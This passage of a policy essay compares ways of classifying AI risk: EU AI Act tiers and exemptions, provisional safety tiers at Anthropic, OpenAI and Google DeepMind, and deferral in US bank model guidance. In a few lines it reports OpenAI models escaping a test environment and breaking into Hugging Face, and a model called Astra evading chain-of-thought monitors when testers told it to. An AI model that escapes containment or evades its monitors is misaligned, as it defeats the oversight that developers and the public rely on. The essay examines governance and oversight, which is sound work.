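The general principles in the European Commission's draft contain no rule that a system counts as high-risk when its classification is in doubt. The Commission makes the provider responsible for the assessment and says that a provider in doubt may ask the AI Act Service Desk or the authorities. Doubt is also not enough under Article 80, since the authority must find that the system is high-risk before it can order the provider to comply.

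The claim fits the exceptions better, because a provider has to demonstrate that one of the four conditions holds. If it can't, a listed system stays in the high tier. But this doesn't help when the provider and the authority disagree about whether the system's use is on the list.

The Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission was supposed to publish them by 2 February 2026 but did not release a draft until 19 May. Consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page. Secure Privacy reports that the Commission intended to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. It does not appear to have done so by early December.

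### Systems sold for any purpose

The draft does lean towards high risk when nobody knows what customers will do with a general-purpose system. The Commission would treat such a system as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes the high-risk uses, especially where the system is capable of those uses and the provider could reasonably foresee them. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it, for example if the terms forbid recruitment but a sales video shows a recruiter using the system.

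DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, stresses that the user of a tool such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT decides what it is for in a particular case, and that a user who chooses a high-risk purpose may take on the provider's obligations. The Commission's draft puts more weight on how the provider describes the system. The two rules can operate together. If the provider has clearly and consistently excluded recruitment, the possibility of that use does not put its system in the high-risk tier. An employer that uses the system to screen applicants anyway becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties.

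Under the amended Act, the original developer must normally cooperate with the new provider, in this case the employer, by supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. This duty does not apply if the developer clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. An employer that ignored this exclusion would have to assess a model it didn't build, using only the information it could find itself.

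For the developer, clearly excluding a high-risk use is much cheaper than evaluating the system. The exclusion keeps the system out of the high tier and removes the duty to share what the developer knows. But the developer loses business in the excluded fields, since an employer with a careful legal department will buy something else. A developer that wants those customers has to enter the high tier and accept its duties. Measuring the system's risk in recruitment, without excluding that use or accepting the duties, would not change its class.

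### Uses on no list

A provider has no high-risk duties under Annex III if its system's intended purpose includes none of the listed uses, however dangerous the system is. The Commission calls the list exhaustive. Very similar systems can therefore be classified differently. For example, the list covers software that scores people's creditworthiness but not software that scores only companies. A tool that grades students is high-risk, while one that gives them feedback for practice generally is not, even if the feedback is poor.

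An AI system can also be high-risk because it is part of a product that already has its own EU safety laws, such as a lift or medical device. This applies if the AI is a safety component and the product has to undergo a third-party conformity assessment. A component can count as a safety component either because its purpose is to prevent harm or because its failure would endanger people or property. The 2026 amendments exclude components used solely for non-safety purposes such as convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry, cited by Secure Privacy, gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. The maker may sell it as a way to save fuel, but its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion.

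This product rule comes closer than the list does to classifying systems by how dangerous they are. The provider has to work out what would happen if the component failed. A convenience feature can stay out of the high tier if the analysis shows that a failure would be harmless, but it enters that tier if the analysis finds that a failure could cause an explosion. This gives manufacturers a commercial reason not to investigate thoroughly, although ordinary product liability gives them a reason to do so.

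Testing does not change the tier of an unlisted system. A provider that tests such a system and finds it alarming is treated the same under the high-risk rules as one that never tested. Some duties apply regardless of tier, such as telling people they are talking to a machine, and the Act's bans and other laws still apply.

The Commission can add a use to the list by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. The use must fall within the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. To cover a dangerous use in any other area, the legislators have to amend the Act itself.

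### The chemistry model, route by route

If the open model that the small firm retrained on chemistry papers originally took 10²⁴ operations to train, and the retraining added one per cent, the total is about a tenth of the threshold, so the Act does not presume systemic risk. The model could still belong in the systemic-risk tier if it had high-impact capabilities. But the Act measures those against the most advanced general-purpose models, and a model that is outstanding only at chemistry might fail that comparison and still be good enough to help somebody make a nerve agent.

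Chemical research is not one of the eight areas on the Act's high-risk list. If the firm sells its model purely as a laboratory assistant, it needs no exception and has nothing to register. But if its website offers help with every task in a university chemistry department, including marking exams, the model is high-risk because grading students is a listed use. The nerve agents play no part in that classification, and the firm could reverse it by rewriting the website and ruling out exam marking in all its other documents.

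If it does that, the model falls into the residual tier, which also includes spam filters, and a test showing that it gives expert-level advice on nerve agents would not create any high-risk duties. The Commission could not change this with a delegated act, because chemical research lies outside the eight areas. Criminal law and weapons law would still apply to anyone who used the advice, and the firm might be liable for its part in the harm. Those laws give the firm a reason to test its model that classification under the Act does not.

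If the model's training had taken more than 10²⁵ operations, the provider would have to notify the Commission and either show that the model posed no systemic risk or evaluate it for dangers of this kind. Most of the Act's precaution about weapons thus depends on how much computation went into a model, which is a reasonable guide to its general capability but a poor guide to what a small model trained for one subject can do.

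### The postponement and the systems already on sale

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. The 2026 amending regulation moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, mainly because the technical standards, the guidance and the national authorities were not ready. The delay resembles deferral in its effect, but the classes are mostly known, so a provider of a CV-ranking tool can already tell which tier its product will fall into.

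The power to reclassify excepted systems has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80* page, but because of the postponement, the classification rules it is meant to enforce start 16 months later.

The delay also enlarges an exemption. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly afterwards. To qualify under the original Act, a provider had to get its system onto the market before 2 August 2026. For listed uses, it now has until 2 December 2027. According to the amending regulation, a provider that has lawfully sold or put into service one unit of a given type and model before the deadline can go on selling others like it, with no extra duties or certification, as long as the design stays the same.

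A company that sells its first copy of a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 could still be selling the tool in 2032 without the risk management, documentation or registration that a competitor would need for an identical product launched a month later. Suppose an audit in 2029 finds that the tool marks down women who have taken career breaks, and that fixing this requires a significant change to the design. The fix would end the exemption and make every high-risk duty apply at once. If the company never does the audit, or does it and leaves the tool alone, it keeps the exemption. Discrimination law would still give the company a strong reason to find and fix the problem, but the AI Act would give it a reason not to.

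How often systems lose the exemption will depend on what counts as a significant change. Developers update most AI products frequently, and a company that retrains its model every few months may lose the exemption quickly. A company that leaves its system untouched for years would keep it longest, though it is not obvious that an old system nobody has re-examined should get lighter treatment.

The exemption does not cover the Act's outright bans. It is also temporary for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes. A tool that a welfare office uses to assess benefit claims therefore has a compliance deadline, but a private bank's credit-scoring system does not.

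## The case for provisional tiers, and how AI developers have used them

Under most of the AI Act's rules, a provider cannot use new knowledge about its system to change the system's class. A provisional tier, by contrast, lets a scheme act on a suspicion now and correct the class when the named evidence is available.

Suppose there are 100 new models, each of which might help an amateur make a biological weapon. Ten of them actually could, and a study to identify those ten takes six months. If the regulator waits for the results before classifying the models, the ten dangerous ones are on sale without special safeguards in the meantime. If it puts all 100 in a high tier, 90 developers pay to meet a full set of duties that their models don't warrant. Under a provisional tier, all 100 developers might have to block questions about pathogens during the study but could otherwise sell their models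 as usual. The 90 whose models the study cleared could then drop the block.

With a provisional tier, safeguards can be narrower than under a precautionary default, and developers know from the start which evidence will count. Both advantages shrink when the technology changes quickly. If developers replace their models every six months, the study ends just as the models it covered go out of use, leaving the same uncertainty about successors that nobody has studied.

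Other fields use the idea too. Banks sometimes use a model before they have finished validating it, and US regulators let companies make some new chemicals under temporary restrictions while tests are pending.

### The parts of a provisional tier

People often call a safeguard provisional when they only mean that they might change it one day. A provisional tier that works as described needs five parts:

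- a starting tier, whose duties apply for now;
- interim safeguards, which may be all of that tier's duties or only those aimed at the suspected harm;
- the evidence sought, meaning a named test or study and the results that would move the system up or down;
- a deadline for that evidence; and
- a rule for what happens if the deadline passes without it.

A regulator might start by placing the small firm's retrained chemistry model in the high tier, but apply only that tier's duties related to weapons, such as vetting customers. Meanwhile, the firm would pay for a trial comparing how well people with little training plan a difficult but harmless synthesis with and without the model. If the trial produced no result within nine months, the firm would have to stop selling the model.

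Whether a deadline has any force depends on what happens when a developer misses it. If the restrictions lapse on that date, a developer can escape them by working slowly. If they continue unchanged, the deadline has no effect. If they tighten, the developer has a reason to finish on time, but a study can run late through nobody's fault, so the regulator would probably have to allow extensions for good cause.

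### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic used something close to a provisional tier in May 2025. The company groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and until then it had released every model under ASL-2. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic would test whether a model was far enough below each capability threshold to stay at its current level. If it could not show this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold. For Claude Opus 4, the threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

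Anthropic needed more than a low test score to show that a model was below the threshold. It had to identify the most likely ways of misusing the model, and to test versions without safety training because refusals can hide a model's capabilities. Its testers also had to match the effort of a realistic attacker, and it had to forecast how far scores might rise before the next round of tests.

Opus 4 was the first model for which Anthropic could not clearly rule out the need for ASL-3. In the announcement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, the company called its use of ASL-3 safeguards "precautionary and provisional". It had ruled out the need for ASL-4 for Opus 4, and the need for ASL-3 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

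Anthropic said moving early also let it develop and refine the safeguards before it needed them. It used narrow classifiers, separate AI systems that screen questions and answers, which blocked extended help with weapons work but were not meant to stop someone from looking up the formula for sarin. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. One control limited how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy the large weights file.

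Anthropic therefore had a starting tier and interim safeguards. It described the evidence it wanted only loosely, as further evaluation of the model's weapons-related abilities, and said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold. The announcement set no deadline and gave no rule for handling inconclusive results.

### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

When it published the third version of its policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) still described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high, and even an extensive laboratory trial had left the question open.

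Anthropic also changed the structure of the policy. In earlier versions, it committed to keeping the risk from its models acceptably low whatever other companies did. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Besides the ambiguity, its stated reasons were a political climate hostile to regulation and safeguards that one company might be unable to put in place alone. RAND, a US research organisation, had described its highest security standard for model weights as "currently not possible".

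A developer's plans for its own models can differ a good deal from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has a threshold for models that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological or chemical weapon. For such a model, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. It recommends that the industry meet a standard high enough that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get round the safeguards reliably or do catastrophic harm with a stolen model.

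The threshold that Opus 4 might have passed now covers only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic promises to keep ASL-3 safeguards or better ones for that threshold, and no longer leaves open the possibility of removing them.

Version 3.4 also lacks the old rule that a model counts as over the threshold until Anthropic has shown otherwise. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months discussing whether it believes its models have crossed each threshold. The reviews now follow a regular schedule, which they did not in 2025, but an undecided result no longer has a fixed consequence.

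### How Anthropic classed its models in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, a threshold in the older policy. Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage work, as it had promised to do for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

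Anthropic thus did roughly what the higher tier would have required while maintaining that the model belonged in the lower one. This seems a sensible use of an interim safeguard, because writing a report is much less burdensome than holding back a model, and the report contains much of the analysis needed to decide which tier the model belongs in.

In June Anthropic sold one model as two products. According to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), anyone could use Fable 5, but its safeguards passed questions on some topics to a weaker model. Mythos 5 was the same model with some of the safeguards lifted, and only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers could use it. Anthropic set Fable's safeguards conservatively, knowing they would catch harmless requests, and reported that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

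Two months later Anthropic cut its blocks on biology by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It still barred work with obvious dual uses, such as virology and toxicology. A developer can evidently loosen interim safeguards without deciding the model's risk tier, because it can count false alarms much more easily than it can measure the model's contribution to a weapon that nobody has built. Anthropic still had two versions in November, when its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organisations in biomedical research and cybersecurity to apply for the less restricted one.

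Classifications near the thresholds remained uncertain. In September Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 above the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and, with some uncertainty, below the one for novel weapons. It also tested how well a version of the model that would not refuse requests could run an influence campaign. The score was in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher threshold for harmful manipulation, but the company called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Under a rule like the one Anthropic had applied to weapons in 2025, an inconclusive result would have been enough to place the model in the higher class.

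Another threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A company reaches it if it has a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by nine, a year at double the pace multiplies it by 81.

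In July Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 did not cross this threshold. On 9 November it said the same of Mythos 5.2, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

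This went further than the 2025 decision on Opus 4, when Anthropic acted because it could not rule out certain capabilities in a finished model. In November 2026 it changed its assessment because of models that did not exist yet. Zinner argues that this should be allowed because benchmarks lag behind research, and by the time they show faster progress, the research that caused it is already over.

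In the filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications of its finding. Its plan for this threshold includes keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for threats from insiders, whether people or models. The policy also requires outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic based its finding on a trend and held that its newest released model had not crossed it, so someone reading the policy literally might conclude that no model yet triggers the review.

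### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes software, became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level, but took this precaution because it could not rule it out.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, soon complained that OpenAI had released the model without all the safeguards its class required. OpenAI's framework linked High capability in cybersecurity to safeguards against both misuse by customers and misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. The Midas Project argued that the misalignment safeguards were missing, and that OpenAI had therefore broken California's law on frontier AI, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

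OpenAI disputed this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability and was confident it had complied with the law.

OpenAI and the Midas Project agreed on the model's tier but disagreed about what that tier required. If OpenAI is right, an outsider could not tell from the published framework which safeguards a High model would get. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI classified the model as High without meeting all the tier's requirements. Either way, the interim safeguards were not clear enough in advance, though they should be the easiest part of a provisional tier to write down.

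OpenAI set no public date for settling whether GPT-5.3-Codex really was High. Stronger models soon made the question less important, and by the summer the company was assessing its GPT-5.6 models at that level.

### Astra, from suspicion to confirmation

OpenAI came closer to a full provisional tier with Astra. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. On 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out these capabilities in Astra. It published that conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

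Because of this suspicion, OpenAI required staff to work with the model in isolated environments with restricted access to networks and tools. It used automated monitors to watch everything the model did as an agent, and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter security rules. It also planned for government agencies and safety organisations to test the model. The framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and a White House official said that the company had told the administration voluntarily.

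*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by 18 August OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards. The company's largest planned run was still on hold, and monitoring used extra computation equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used.

Astra's provisional class caused only part of the slowdown. OpenAI also cited an incident in July, when other OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Astra's case is therefore not reliable evidence of how much a provisional Critical class slows a developer down by itself.

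One of OpenAI's monitoring rules is a good example of a complete provisional classification. When a monitor detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule specifies the evidence, the deadline and what happens if the teams miss it. OpenAI had published nothing as definite for Astra's tier.

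On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws during the test. In expert-led tests, it also built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a web file.

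The confirmation changed the model's class, but OpenAI had already been building most of the safeguards. The company restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the result, because the new security requirements were in place. It then limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. It expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, so the Critical class also had interim safeguards.

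When OpenAI released Astra, it monitored every task in which the model used tools. The monitors read Astra's chain of thought, the model's working notes. OpenAI disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI found Astra better behaved overall, but the monitors, which had been among the main interim safeguards, had become less reliable with a more capable model.

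OpenAI settled Astra's class in less than four weeks without a public deadline. It probably moved faster because the model was not yet on sale and each week of delay cost the company revenue. Anthropic was already selling Opus 4 under ASL-3, so it had less reason to hurry. A regulator might get some of the benefit of a deadline by requiring developers to settle a model's class before release, but only where they can get the evidence that quickly. OpenAI could find out in an afternoon whether an attack on a browser worked, but a developer could not find out that quickly whether a biological weapon would work.

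### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind tries to act before a model's risk becomes uncertain. Its framework defines Critical Capability Levels, which are thresholds for dangerous abilities such as help with cyberattacks. For each level, the company also sets a lower alert threshold, which a model should reach before it or a successor can cross the critical level between two rounds of tests. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company examines how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan.

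In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for one of its cybersecurity levels but not the level itself. The company thought a later version might reach that level within months and sped up its work on safeguards.

An alert threshold gives a developer time, which Anthropic and OpenAI were short of when their tests stopped giving clear results. But it does less than a provisional tier, because crossing it only starts an investigation and a plan, whereas under Anthropic's 2025 policy a failure to rule out the danger triggered a known set of safeguards at once. An alert threshold also depends on a test that can still distinguish a model near the threshold from one well below it. If models already score close to the maximum, all of them will trigger the alert.

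### Temporary tiers that stay

None of these provisional classifications ended with the developer moving the model to a lower tier. Anthropic made the safeguards it introduced for Opus 4 a standing commitment, GPT-5.3-Codex stopped being important before anyone settled its risk class, and Astra turned out to be as dangerous as OpenAI had feared. Critics of provisional tiers expect this because, once the safeguards are in place, nobody inside the company gains much by arguing that they are unnecessary, and anyone who removes them will get the blame if something goes wrong.

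However, the suspicions may have been right. Each new model tends to be more capable than the last, so if it is unclear whether one model needs the higher tier, its successors usually will. A temporary tier becoming permanent therefore matters less, provided the safeguards are inexpensive. Anthropic reported that it could put ASL-3 in place at reasonable cost. This defence does not work for the chemistry firm, which may sell the same model for years and would bear an unnecessary restriction throughout.

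A deadline would help, and Anthropic has shown that it can set one for uncertain research. In February 2026 it gave itself until 1 January 2027 to become at least as good at finding weaknesses in its weapons classifiers as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined, though it had only moderate confidence of succeeding. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October. That deadline was for work on a safeguard, but the company could also set one for gathering evidence about a model's tier. If it still had no clear answer by then, it would at least have to announce that and say what it was going to do.

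### Developers as their own judges

In all these cases the developer wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests and decided what the results meant. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. When the Midas Project challenged OpenAI, the company interpreted its own framework. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, credits Anthropic with honesty about the limits of its policy but notes that the new system still relies largely on the company's reports about itself.

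Outside review can correct some of this. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 put the acceleration of its research at less than a factor of two, the point at which the threshold could apply. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted version and calculated from Anthropic's own figures that the factor was 1.97, which is much closer to the threshold than a reader might assume from "less than 2". METR thought that the public version understated the acceleration and that the company might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

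The review was also limited because, as Zinner reports, Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing some of the evidence, including forecasts for future models. Those forecasts would be the obvious evidence to check now that the company has based its finding on expectations.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a stronger remedy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he makes embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees, one of five principles for a US law. Anthropic has already begun working with some. Evaluators with that access could notice a company interpreting an awkward result favourably much sooner than an outsider who receives a finished report. But the company will still decide a model's tier unless a law gives evaluators the power to change it.

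### Who else acts on a precaution?

Anthropic had hoped that when a model passed one of its thresholds, and the company applied the safeguards and published its evidence, other companies and governments would act too. When it published version 3, it admitted that its internal uncertainty had made "a weak external case" for action across the industry. If a company says it can't rule out a danger, its rivals have nothing to verify, and they can reply that their own tests have not shown the danger exists.

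Other developers copied some of Anthropic's methods. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, and some companies later added classifiers against biological weapons. But the frameworks came well before any model was in a precautionary tier, so they are evidence that the policy influenced other developers and provide little evidence about whether a provisional class did.

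Astra offers a more direct test. Twelve days after OpenAI announced its suspicion, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases or giving selected partners access first, but that neither was stopping. Anthropic said its guardrails already prevented the sort of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. The leading companies did sign a joint letter about "pacing" their work. OpenAI's later evidence was more concrete, since a government can run a working attack itself. But a series of security incidents had alarmed the whole industry that summer, and their effect is hard to separate from Astra's.

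A provisional tier is mainly meant to limit the risk from the model it covers, not to persuade others. Filters on Opus 4 make it harder to misuse Opus 4 whether or not a competitor copies them. It is less clear how much they protect the public, because a would-be poisoner blocked by a filter can try another company's model. Companies could make a provisional tier more persuasive by agreeing beforehand on which result would count as passing a threshold. It would then be harder for any of them to dismiss that result when a competitor got it first.

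### Rewriting the next tier

A developer that writes its own tiers can change them when the next one looks hard to meet. Anthropic's treatment of AI that accelerates AI research is a clear example. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a model that could dramatically accelerate progress would have required at least the ASL-4 security standard, which was meant to stop governments from stealing it. Version 3.4 recommends security at about that level for the industry, while Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research along with its logging, testing and reports. When the company announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, it was no longer committed to the older standard. The two versions define the threshold somewhat differently, so it isn't certain that the old rule would have applied, but it covered much the same danger.

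Critics had objected to smaller changes earlier. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused the company of altering a commitment around the time it activated ASL-3. One reader wondered whether Anthropic had technically kept its word by "treating" Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without finding that it was one. The company's list of changes shows that in March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. In May, days before releasing Opus 4, it also stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic justified this by saying that weapons misuse was more likely to come from users getting round the filters than from theft.

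Anthropic defends the larger change by arguing that if one careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace and the careful one will lose its influence. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* describes the change as a retreat from an earlier pledge to pause. Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. It makes no such promise for a close race with careless rivals, when it would have the most to lose by pausing.

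A developer may revise a threshold for reasons other than avoiding its requirements. In July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research so that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. This made the threshold harder to meet, but four months later the company declared that it had met it. Anthropic also publishes a list of its changes, which lets outsiders make comparisons like the one above. California's law allows large developers to make significant changes to their frameworks but requires them to publish and justify those changes.

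At the end of November, Anthropic went beyond what its policy required by pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is some evidence that the company will bear a cost without a rule that forces it to. But it can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and competitors don't have to join. For a provisional tier to hold when it becomes expensive, someone other than the developer would have to control the next tier's duties and the procedure for changing them.

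## The case for deferral, and how bank guidance treats unassessed models

A provisional tier works only if somebody can write sensible interim duties and name the evidence that would settle a system's class. People who favour deferral think that for some new technologies nobody knows enough to do either. They would allow the system to be used under general law, watch what happens and decide on its class later.

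US bank regulators took this approach to generative AI in April 2026. Suppose a large American bank buys a language model from an outside supplier and uses it to run a website chatbot that answers customers' questions about mortgages. The bank doesn't know how often the chatbot will be wrong, or how many customers will act on a wrong answer.

### Why not classify the chatbot now?

Anybody who put the chatbot in a tier today would mostly be guessing, and supporters of deferral worry that the guess would last. Congress took 21 years to give simple new medical devices a dedicated way out of the highest class. US bank regulators kept their 2011 guidance on models for 15 years. According to an American Banker opinion piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), that guidance suited credit models whose behaviour a bank could fully understand in advance. Banks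 then had to apply it to tools that suppliers update continuously. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group with an interest in lighter rules, complains that examiners sometimes hold AI to outdated expectations, which makes banks hesitate to modernise, as the news site PYMNTS reported.

Real-world use also produces evidence that laboratory testing can't. Testers might write ten thousand mortgage questions and still miss one that a customer asks during a divorce. The American Banker piece calls full validation before deployment "nearly impossible" for such tools, because their behaviour changes after deployment and users keep finding new purposes for them. That may be true, but the bank can still check beforehand whether the chatbot quotes the right interest rates. Use also produces evidence only if somebody keeps records, so if deferral frees the bank from logging what its chatbot tells people,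 the bank loses the information that was the reason for waiting.

Deferral suspends only a scheme's special duties. If the chatbot steers Black applicants away from cheaper loans, the same anti-discrimination law applies to the bank as if a human adviser had done it. In January 2024, officials from four US agencies stressed that banks are responsible for the AI they use, even when they buy it from someone else, and that the agencies already had authority to regulate it, according to ABA Banking Journal (2024). Courts and tribunals can also decide AI cases without AI-specific law. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares.

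But general law is usually enforced after someone has suffered a loss, noticed it and complained. If the chatbot wrongly tells a customer that the bank would refuse her a mortgage, and she never applies, she may not know she has anything to complain about.

Supporters of deferral add that a wrong class can do more harm than no class, since people tend to stop checking once they have a label. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) gives the example of credit ratings in the early 2000s, when investors and regulators treated everything rated AAA as equally low-risk, from the bonds of sound companies to complicated securities assembled from risky slices of other securities. Without a rating, a buyer might have looked harder at the complicated securities. But the episode also supports the case for finer classes, and the Systemic Risk Centre describes the mistake as "painting with too broad of a brush".

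Keeping a tool out of use can also be dangerous. The American Banker piece supposes that attackers are probably already targeting banks with tools equivalent to Anthropic's Mythos, which finds software flaws at machine speed. If so, a bank that can't use AI to defend itself because its validation process was built for loan-loss models faces more risk with fewer tools. This is Sunstein's argument about medicines applied to bank security. It is a reason not to put unassessed tools in a high-risk tier with slow approval, but a fast approval route for defensive tools would address the problem just as well as deferral would.

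### When waiting pays

Economists use the term option value for what a decision-maker gains by keeping a choice open until more information arrives. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out a version of it in 1974 for the decision whether to develop wild land, where development can't be undone. If the next few years will show more clearly what the land is worth in its natural state, that is a reason to wait, even when building looks slightly better today.

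A strict tier can also be hard to undo, because banks can't recover what they spend setting up for it. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that mortgage chatbots are harmful, and that a tier strict enough to prevent the harm would cost banks $12 million to set up. Acting now costs $12 million either way. If a year of use would show whether the chatbots are harmful, the regulator could wait and impose the tier only if they are, which lowers the expected set-up cost to $3 million. Customers would bear the risk in the meantime. If harmful chatbots would do $20 million of damage that year, the expected damage is $5 million, and the total expected cost of waiting is $8 million. Waiting becomes more expensive than acting now if harmful chatbots would do more than $36 million of damage in the first year.

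This argument works only if the year of use reveals how risky the model is. Many bad mortgage decisions come to light only when a fixed rate ends, perhaps five years later, so a regulator who waited one year would have accepted the damage and learnt very little. The size of the worst case matters even more. If the small firm's retrained chemistry model contributed to a single nerve agent attack, the harm could far exceed the burden of any tier, and nobody could reverse it. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning would then favour holding back the model, since the release is the step that can't be undone.

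### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a further problem with waiting in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harms. By the time they can see the harms, so many firms and habits depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Writers on technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma.

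Supporters of deferral stress how little anyone knows at first, while critics stress that there may be little anyone can do later. In the example above, suppose that during the year of waiting the banks close the call centres that used to answer mortgage questions. Imposing the strict tier afterwards might then cost $30 million instead of $12 million. That would raise the expected cost of waiting from $8 million to $12.5 million, making it slightly better for the regulator to act at once.

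Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they could easily correct, because he did not think better forecasting would solve this problem. For the bank, that might mean keeping some of its call-centre staff, signing a contract that lets it change supplier, and making sure someone can switch the chatbot off. These measures are useful whatever the chatbot's true risk. But if a regulator requires them, the chatbot is now subject to special requirements, and the regulator has moved some way from deferral towards a provisional tier.

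### How American banks rate a model

Bank regulators didn't defer because they lacked a way of classifying models. The guidance that three US agencies issued on 17 April 2026, which bankers know by its Federal Reserve number, SR 26-2, describes one in some detail. For the agencies, a model is a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) bases the rating on these elements:

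- inherent risk, which grows with the model's complexity and the number of assumptions behind it, and also reflects the quality of its inputs and gaps in the data;
- exposure, meaning how much the model's output matters to business decisions, which a bank can often measure by the size of the portfolio; and
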